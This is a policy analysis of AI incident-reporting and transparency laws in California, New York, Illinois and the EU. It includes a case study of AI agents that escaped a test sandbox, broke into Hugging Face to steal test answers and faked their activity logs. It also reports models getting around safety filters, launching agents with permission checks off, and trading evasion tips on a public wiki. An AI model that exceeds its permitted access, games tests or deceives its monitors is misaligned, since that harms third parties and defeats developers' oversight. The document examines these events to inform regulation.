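The longest-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labor. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that ten developers averaged 37 points in October 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024, but part of the increase may come from a change in method, since developers were now asked to submit information themselves. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), found an average of only 40 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

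The 18-point drop probably exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The low average is still informative because companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. SB 53 won't fix that, since it doesn't require them to publish either. The index came out just before the law took effect, so it serves as a baseline and can't show the law's effects.

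Safety tests have also drawn criticism. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of reviewers grades companies, found in December that more companies were testing for severe risks and sharing the results. But the tests covered too few risks and often had weak validity, meaning they might not measure the intended danger. The reviewers also found that outside reviews were far from independent. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and scheming as solid. These grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, but they reflect the quality of the tests, which a count of disclosures does not.

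The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which provides early evidence of how companies respond to compulsory disclosure. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AI Accountability Lab reported finding 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing, excluding models that have until 2027. By that count, about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed. The lab graded 38 of them, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness, because they lacked actionable detail. The grades are preliminary and concern training data rather than safety, but they suggest that companies may publish a required document without making it useful.

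### The internal-use summary

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Cal OES learns about the risks of this internal use through a quarterly summary. A large developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling Cal OES in writing. In Illinois, a different schedule will need the state agency's agreement.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures and required confidential summaries instead. A developer must summarize "any assessment" it has made, so a developer that made none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to file. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal use, but the law doesn't specify how often it must make these assessments.

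Internal use matters because a company's own models may work on its code and research with access that no customer has. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model getting around safety filters and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks, and that these cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a rate just under that, ten million responses would still include almost a thousand cases. A model with worse intentions could use the same access to sabotage safety research or help someone steal its weights.

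A developer's most capable model may never be released to the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers two models that the company has no plans to release, which it calls Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on the test with the 85% mark, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was specialized for internal work, or because it was too capable or dangerous to release. If Anthropic never deploys Model 2, it will never have to publish a transparency report on it.

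Three months is also a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The gaps of 84 and 69 days were both shorter than a quarter. A company could start using a model internally just after one filing and release its successor before the next. The August risk report has a similar lag, since it describes the situation as of July 15.

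Very little is known about how companies have used the confidential channel. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for the summaries but doesn't show how many have been filed. A large developer that has assessed internal use every quarter and kept to the default schedule should have filed at least three by December 2026. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, and the yearly report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers critical safety incidents. The state could therefore receive summaries for years without telling the public how many companies file them.

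## Recognizing and reporting a safety incident

Transparency reports and internal-use summaries cover the risks a model might pose. After an incident, the developer must decide whether the law requires it to report what happened, sometimes within a few days. California and the EU already have incident-reporting requirements, and New York and Illinois will from January 1, 2027.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

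The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, contains the same list, as does the Illinois law:

- *Weight theft*: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophic harm*: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
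- *Loss of control*: a loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- *Deception*: a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weight theft and loss of control qualify only if someone is hurt, though any bodily injury is enough, even a broken arm. A model that escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone would fall into neither category, and it would also miss the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that California's rules did not cover a real case, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

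Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the list, limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late changes to SB 53. Before those changes, in July 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave theft of sensitive technical details as an example of what companies would have to report.

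SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines weight theft more broadly. There, a theft counts if it results in death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property", and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. This definition doesn't change what the developer must report, but it affects which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Stolen weights are arguably lost property, so an engineer who guards them has a good claim to protection even when the company has no duty to report their theft. The Illinois General Assembly used the narrower definition for both purposes.

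### How large a catastrophe must be

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths. The threshold is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The statutes don't specify whether the harm that occurs must be as large as the harm the company feared.

Suppose a terrorist group uses expert help from a model to make a nerve agent. It hopes to kill thousands of people but kills six before the police stop it. The statute's wording better supports the reading that a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties, though one could argue that the risk has already materialized because the danger the statute describes has led to real deaths. Still, a developer that did not report the six deaths would be relying on a fine point of grammar, and filing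 a short confidential report would take very little effort.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, so a model that repeats a recipe from a textbook doesn't create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable", which might exclude disasters that nobody could have expected, even though authorities would presumably most want reports of those.

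### When deception counts

Deception is the only category that doesn't require any harm, but it has several other conditions. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer, and must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. If a model switches off its own logging and doesn't try to hide it, it may have subverted the monitoring without deceiving anyone.

The exception for evaluations makes sense because researchers build scenarios that tempt models to deceive them, and a company that had to report every resulting deception would have reason to run fewer of these tests. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. It shouldn't apply when a model hides its actions from a monitor during an ordinary test of coding skill, or when it deceives people during training or everyday use inside the company.

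The hardest condition to apply is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the statutes don't specify a baseline for the increase. A developer could compare the risk with its own last assessment, or with what it believed just before the event. Some cases are easy under either baseline. A model that lies about a failed software test reveals little about its potential to kill 50 people, while one that secretly copies its weights to an outside server reveals a lot.

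Other cases are less clear, such as those in which Mythos 5.1 got around Anthropic's safeguards to finish its assigned tasks. A developer could reasonably conclude that these cases did not increase catastrophic risk. But it would reach this conclusion alone, using logs that the state would see only if the developer chose to report.

### The EU's wider list

The AI Act requires much less harm. It defines a serious incident, in the passage that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

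- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes this definition next to the Act's examples of systemic risk, such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. The comparison shows that a reportable incident can be far smaller than the risks that bring a model under these rules.

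Suppose a user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, EU rules would probably require the model's developer to report the death. None of the state categories would fit, since nobody stole the weights, nobody lost control of the model in the usual sense, and one death doesn't count as a catastrophe.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, even if no one is injured. These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether a thief takes the weights or a model copies itself out of secure storage.

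Stealing a model's weights seems to be a serious incident even if no further harm follows, since the theft could count as serious harm to property and the Code expressly sets a deadline for reporting the exfiltration of weights. A company might argue otherwise, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's list of harms doesn't include cybersecurity breaches. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on serious incidents doesn't settle the matter, because it covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category, and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

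The Code's list and deadlines apply only to companies that follow it. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act (METR, 2026). The Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and doesn't give a number of days.

### Deadlines and what starts them

| Regime | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
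|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| New York (from 2027) | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
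| All three states, if life is at risk | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

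When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. In California, a developer that suspects an incident but needs three weeks to confirm it could argue that it didn't "discover" the incident until then. In New York and Illinois, the deadline would start once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, and a regulator could later check its logs and emails to see when that was. Under the EU Code, a developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

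New York's rule was a late compromise. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted to require reports only when an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders negotiated the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief standard.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and announces a plan to use them in an attack the next day. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft isn't a critical safety incident and the rule doesn't apply. Any sensible company would still call the police, but these laws wouldn't require it to. Of the four categories of incident, only deception can trigger the rule before anyone has suffered harm.

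It is also unclear whether a company that gives the 24-hour warning must still file the ordinary report. The California and New York statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean the warning replaces the report. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois warning as a separate notification. Doing both is safer, especially since the police may not pass the information on to the agency that oversees AI.

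### What goes into a report

The states' reporting forms have to cover only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A company that learns more later "may" file an amended report. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, also uses "may." A developer could therefore report that a model had injured someone, discover the cause a month later, and never tell the state.

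The EU Code requires the developer to finish the account. The initial report covers seven points:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and the victims
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's role
6. the developer's response
7. any action the developer recommends to the authorities

If the developer doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means taking measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and any connected patterns the developer found while monitoring the model.

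The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says it would have expected the template to include a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also stresses that companies need to start keeping records before an incident happens, because they may have lost or overwritten important evidence by the time they notice one. The Code requires them to keep their documentation for at least five years.

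### A theft in April 2027

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and offers its model in the EU and all three states. Someone steals the weights, and three weeks later the developer learns of a death linked to the theft. The dates below are based on calendar days, assuming the developer files each EU report on its due date.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the developer must do |
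|---|---|---|
| Sunday, April 4 | The developer discovers that someone has copied the weights. Nobody is hurt. | EU: prepare a report within five days. States: nothing. |
| Friday, April 9 | | EU: file the initial report on the theft. |
| Sunday, April 25, noon | Investigators present strong evidence that criminals used the stolen model to alter a hospital's records and that a patient died after getting the wrong drug. | New York and Illinois: report within 72 hours. EU: report the death within 10 days. California: report within 15 days, if this counts as discovery. |
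| Monday, April 26, noon | The criminals still have access to other hospitals. | All three states: by now, warn the police or another suitable authority. |
| Wednesday, April 28, noon | | New York and Illinois: file the reports. |
| Tuesday, May 4 | Forensic tests confirm the link. | California: the 15 days start now, if discovery requires confirmation. |
| Wednesday, May 5 | | EU: report the death. |
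| Friday, May 7 | | EU: file the first four-week update on the theft. |
| Monday, May 10 | | California: file the report, if discovery was on April 25. |
| Wednesday, May 19 | | California: file the report, if discovery was on May 4. |
| Friday, June 4 | | EU: file the second update. |
| Friday, June 18 | The developer finishes its corrective measures. | EU: the 60 days for the final report start. |
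| Tuesday, August 17 | | EU: file the final report. |

The AI Office learns of the theft 19 days before the developer must report it to New York and Illinois, and up to 40 days before the developer must report it to California. The state laws require no report during the first three weeks, when the authorities might still have found the thief or warned hospitals. If the patient had survived unharmed, the state laws might never have required one.

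The developer could also dispute the link to the death. State law requires that the theft "results in" death or injury, and the developer might argue that the criminals could have altered the records without its model. That would be harder to argue in the EU, where an indirect contribution is enough. The Code does not specify whether the death is a new incident or a development in the old one. The developer can avoid the question by reporting the death by May 5, and it could include the four-week update in the same filing.

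If these events had taken place in the autumn of 2026, only the California and EU duties would have applied.

### Actual harm or near misses

The harm requirement fits poorly with the California Legislature's reasons for incident reporting. The Legislature's findings refer to informing authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks", but for three of the four categories, authorities hear about a risk only after it has hurt someone or caused enormous damage.

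Suppose developers must report a loss of control only if it injures someone, and one in every 50 does. On average, 49 harmless cases could then go unreported before the first injury. Those cases might have revealed a shared cause, such as a badly designed test environment, in time to prevent the injury. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as accidents for this reason.

The case for requiring harm is that it gives companies a fairly clear test and keeps trivial reports away from the regulator. Near misses are harder to define. The EU Code calls them situations in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", which, read broadly, could include almost any software bug. Near misses can also be very common, since even a tiny rate of misbehavior like that of Mythos 5.1 adds up over millions of responses. A regulator that received a separate report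 on each case would struggle to find the few that mattered.

The Code lets companies describe near misses in aggregate, as part of the patterns connected to a serious incident. This limits the number of reports, but the AI Office learns of a near miss through this channel only if a serious incident follows. A quarterly count of harmless escapes and monitoring failures, with details of the worst few, would give regulators earlier warning without overwhelming them with reports.

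Thefts of model weights should be rare and fairly easy to define, and a company can't undo one by fixing its software, since the thief keeps the copy. The usual worries about near-miss reporting therefore hardly apply, and the EU's requirement to report a theft within five days seems clearly better than the states' requirement to report one only after it leads to an injury.

### Speed, silence and overload

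A fast report helps stop further harm, but a complete one is more useful for preventing the next incident. Few companies could write a complete report within 72 hours, the deadline in New York and Illinois. If New York required a root-cause analysis by then, it would mostly get guesses. Both states sensibly ask for only a few facts at first, but they don't require companies to supply the rest later. California allows 15 days but doesn't require any more detail.

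Companies might also not report an incident at all. A report can lead to an investigation, and usually only the developer knows about the incident. The laws try to make reporting less risky. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the Commission has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which reporting doesn't automatically lead to penalties, but it cautions that the principle may not hold in practice.

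Vague definitions probably discourage reports more than fear of penalties does. A company that believes a deceptive model hasn't "materially increased" catastrophic risk has no reason to file, and no one outside the company will know that it considered the question. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but none of the three states has a similar provision for incidents that fall just short of the definitions. The public can file reports in all three states, which may help when an incident affects outsiders but not when it happens entirely on a company's own servers.

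State agencies are at less risk than the EU's AI Office of being overwhelmed by reports. So few companies train frontier models that even a much broader definition of an incident would probably produce a manageable number of reports, and the state agencies must review only those that come from developers. The AI Office's list of incidents includes serious harm to mental health and violations of fundamental rights, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to many times a week. To limit the volume, the Code lets companies add similar incidents to the report on the first one, as long as they still meet the first one's deadline.

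## The July 2026 OpenAI incident under the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. No human directed the attack. California and the EU had reporting rules in force, but the public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to announce it.

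### What happened and when

According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

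Most of these dates come from the company's later account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that an agent has internet access it should not have |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the testing continue |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing |
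| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the earlier signs. Those signs could also affect when OpenAI's reporting periods started.

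### The categories that require harm

SB 53's categories of weight theft and loss of control both require a death or an injury. No published account mentions one, so neither category applies.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents in the everyday sense. But at a California legislative hearing on August 10, OpenAI's witness said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings and declined to classify the incident until the company had finished investigating (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

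The catastrophic harm category covers this kind of event, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the incident was too small to qualify. Nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage to count. That overstates the requirement, since one injury would be enough. Her larger complaint that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state learns about serious cyberattacks is still fair.

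### Did the agents' deception count?

The case for a mandatory report depends on deception, the only category that doesn't require harm. Mission Local, citing the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Unless there is an innocent explanation, that looks like an attempt to mislead whoever was monitoring them. Breaking through a security barrier isn't deception in itself.

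The deception must also have taken place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception covers only tests meant to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring whether models could exploit flaws in software. It wanted the agents to attack the software in the test and isolated them so that they wouldn't attack anything else. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

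OpenAI could reply that hacking consists largely of getting around controls, so a hacking test with the filters off is designed to elicit that behavior. But on this reading, a developer would never have to report deception during a hacking test, which is one of the most likely places for dangerous deception to appear. The exception also applies only to evaluations, and OpenAI's own timeline places the first unauthorized messages between agents in a training run in May, two months before the break-in. If agents also deceived the company during training, the exception wouldn't cover that deception.

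The last condition is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI has a better defense on this one, because the agents were stealing test answers, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. It could argue that the incident revealed little about the risk from its products.

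The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers developing a model as well as deploying it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. This response will make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that its estimate of the risk hardly changed.

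On the published evidence, OpenAI had a reasonable but not conclusive argument for not filing. If the deception category applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report was due by August 4. Its public announcement would not have replaced a report to Cal OES.

### What Cal OES concluded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told the August 10 hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Snow didn't say which condition it failed to meet, and acknowledged that the state had learned of this and similar incidents through voluntary public disclosure.

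This testimony is weaker because Snow gave it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, when there was still little public evidence on deception. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception category didn't cover this incident.

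Bauer-Kahan also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When she asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal, Snow answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but gave no number. The exchange shows that the chair of a responsible committee couldn't tell whether companies were complying seven months after the law took effect, though it doesn't show that any company broke the law.

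### New York and Illinois

If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force in July, the result would probably have been much the same, because both use California's four categories. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. His claim is certainly right for the categories that require harm, but debatable for the deception category.

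The deadline would have been much shorter if the deception category applied. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report, which, counted from July 20, ended on July 23. A regulator might have argued that the June 27 alert already gave the company enough facts for a reasonable belief, making the report due on June 30, ten days before the break-in began. This would be true only if staff could already see signs of both deception and increased catastrophic risk, which is a lot to infer from one alert.

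New York's law also requires a link to the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet that requirement if New Yorkers could use it. The unreleased prototype, which did most of the damage, might not, unless OpenAI developed or ran part of it in New York.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have been easier to apply. It made listed kinds of incident reportable if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as quoted by San Francisco Public Press. The March 2026 amendments replaced this test with California's list.

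### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text mostly supports his claim. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls.

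Both descriptions fit the break-in. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The bill didn't require an injury or deception, and its definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General once it had reason to believe an incident had occurred.

OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk of a critical harm increased. For cyberattacks, a critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. Training the model also had to have cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI hasn't published either figure for the prototype. But the increase in risk didn't have to be "material", so Wiener's claim is more likely right than wrong.

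It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down, but OpenAI could already stop its tests and failed for weeks to recognize that it should. The bill's yearly outside audits might have helped more, if the auditors had checked how well the company monitored its tests.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed on July 31 that its models had hacked into three organizations, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company's witness at the California hearing said it had reviewed about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's announcement. An outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The model was told that it had no internet access, and it broke into real organizations whose names resembled those in the exercise.

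These cases are easier to classify under SB 53. Nobody reported an injury, and by Anthropic's account the models thought they were still inside the exercise, so there is no sign that they were deceiving the company. One of the models wasn't a frontier model, so the law wouldn't cover its actions even if they had hurt someone.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta has also disclosed unauthorized access to another organization's systems. The Next Web reports that none of the three developers' incidents triggered California's law, which OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen.

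The other OpenAI case involved DSEwiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. In the spring, OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages there, mostly unnoticed. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions, as AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports. Outside researchers revealed this on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

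According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment rather than a security incident, and said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

### What OpenAI reported to the EU

OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission, but it concerned the German website. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on September 7 that the report had arrived but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the company met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

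In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the consultant Bas Hennis (2026) describes this filing as a serious-incident report, but points out that the Commission didn't name the provision it was filed under and that the event hardly fits the Act's definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and agents filling a dormant wiki with messages did no obvious serious harm to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have reported the event anyway because it had just called for wider disclosure and because a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

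The record on the Hugging Face incident is less clear. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about their incidents, but not whether either company filed a formal serious-incident report. Soares, citing Euractiv, reports that the Commission acknowledged receiving no report on another OpenAI incident in May, in which models escaped a test and interacted with the software distribution service RubyGems.

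If the EU's reporting duties applied, the Hugging Face break-in needed a report more than the wiki incident did. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, and the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, counted from July 20, would have expired on July 25. It is therefore odd that the only filing the Commission has publicly confirmed is for the wiki incident, which was less harmful.

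### The exemption for research

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to the EU. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which Apollo Research quotes in its analysis of internal deployment, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI says the prototype behind most of the attack was for internal research only. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

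The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. This makes sense for a model that eventually reaches customers, because the developer has to deal with its risks before release. It is harder to reconcile with Article 2(8) when the developer never plans to release the model, because the exemption, read literally, would then last for the model's whole life, however dangerous it was.

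The Commission has a few possible ways around this problem. As the law firm Freshfields notes, it treats some internal use of a model, such as use in a process essential to a product, as placing the model on the market. But a prototype taking a hacking test was probably not part of such a process. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned tests outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned a closed test, although its agents did reach the real world.

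The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement distinguished the model from the "pre-release" prototype, which implies that it was already on the market. The model's agents also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it shouldn't protect tests of one that customers can already use. The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It could start with GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack and address the harder question of the prototype later.

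## Deciding what may be kept confidential

A full account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would help other companies protect themselves, but it would also help anyone who wanted to copy the attack. California's law deals with this problem by letting developers black out parts of the documents they publish and by giving the public no right to see the most sensitive filings.

### What disclosure can damage

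Companies worry most about trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A method for cleaning training data could qualify, but a score on a biology test usually wouldn't, since a rival can't build anything with it. Publishing a trade secret destroys it for good, so companies have reason to disclose too little when they are unsure whether something qualifies.

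Disclosure can also weaken security. A safety framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights. Readers benefit from knowing that the company limits staff access, but a list of the servers that hold the weights would mostly help people trying to steal them.

Public safety is a harder case because evidence of a danger can itself be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers have to get it to try, and their records may then contain correct instructions. Even knowing which step the model explains best could save an attacker time.

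Finally, disclosure may make incident reports less candid. An engineer who expects a report to be quoted in a lawsuit will write it cautiously, probably with a lawyer's help, and may leave out the guesses about causes that would be most useful to a regulator.

### Who needs which details

These costs depend on who receives the information, so a developer could prepare several versions of the same test result:

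| Audience | What they need it for | What they should get | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Comparing models; seeing whether a company kept its promises | Thresholds, scores, conclusions, general description of safeguards | Dangerous instructions, ways around the filters |
| Regulator | Checking compliance; responding to incidents | Dates, causes, names of those affected, and the original text when a redaction looks doubtful | Model weights, most training methods |
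| Vetted outsiders, such as biologists or security testers | Judging whether a test was realistic and the conclusion correct | Test tasks, transcripts, access to the model | Business plans, customer data |

SB 53 requires disclosure to the public and, to some extent, to the regulator, which gets summaries and short reports. It gives vetted outsiders no right of access, so they depend on what a developer agrees to show them, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's model.

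### California's redaction rule

The California Legislature allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits. It also omits compliance with foreign law, so a company that wanted to redact a detail at the request of a European government would have to justify the redaction on one of the listed grounds.

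A developer that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years. A company that publishes a redacted report on March 1, 2027, should keep the full text until at least March 1, 2032.

The company doesn't need approval before redacting a document, and it doesn't have to send the original to the state. The Attorney General could seek the unredacted version in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that the company had hidden too much. Readers therefore depend heavily on the description of what is missing.

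The rule also has a large gap, because it applies to text that a company removes from a document, while the transparency report only has to contain summaries. A company that writes a vaguer summary has nothing to redact or justify. An honest developer that writes a detailed report and redacts two paragraphs may look more secretive than one that never wrote them.

### Redacting a biology test

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps people with basic training plan the production of a known pathogen. Its framework treats a model as dangerous if it at least doubles their success rate compared with web search. The developer could publish this:

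> Biological risk: [REDACTED to protect public safety and trade secrets]. The results support release with our planned safeguards.

Or it could publish this:

> Ninety people attempted the planning tasks. Six of 30 succeeded with web search, 18 of 30 with the unfiltered model and 7 of 30 with the filtered model. The unfiltered model exceeds our threshold and the filtered model does not. [REDACTED to protect public safety: the pathogen, the tasks, the stage at which the model helped most, and four prompts that got past the filters. These details would help someone plan an attack or avoid the filters.]

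The first version hides the most important fact, that the model tripled the success rate and crossed the company's own threshold. It is also hard to defend under the statute, because the number of participants wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and the company doesn't explain which parts are trade secrets.

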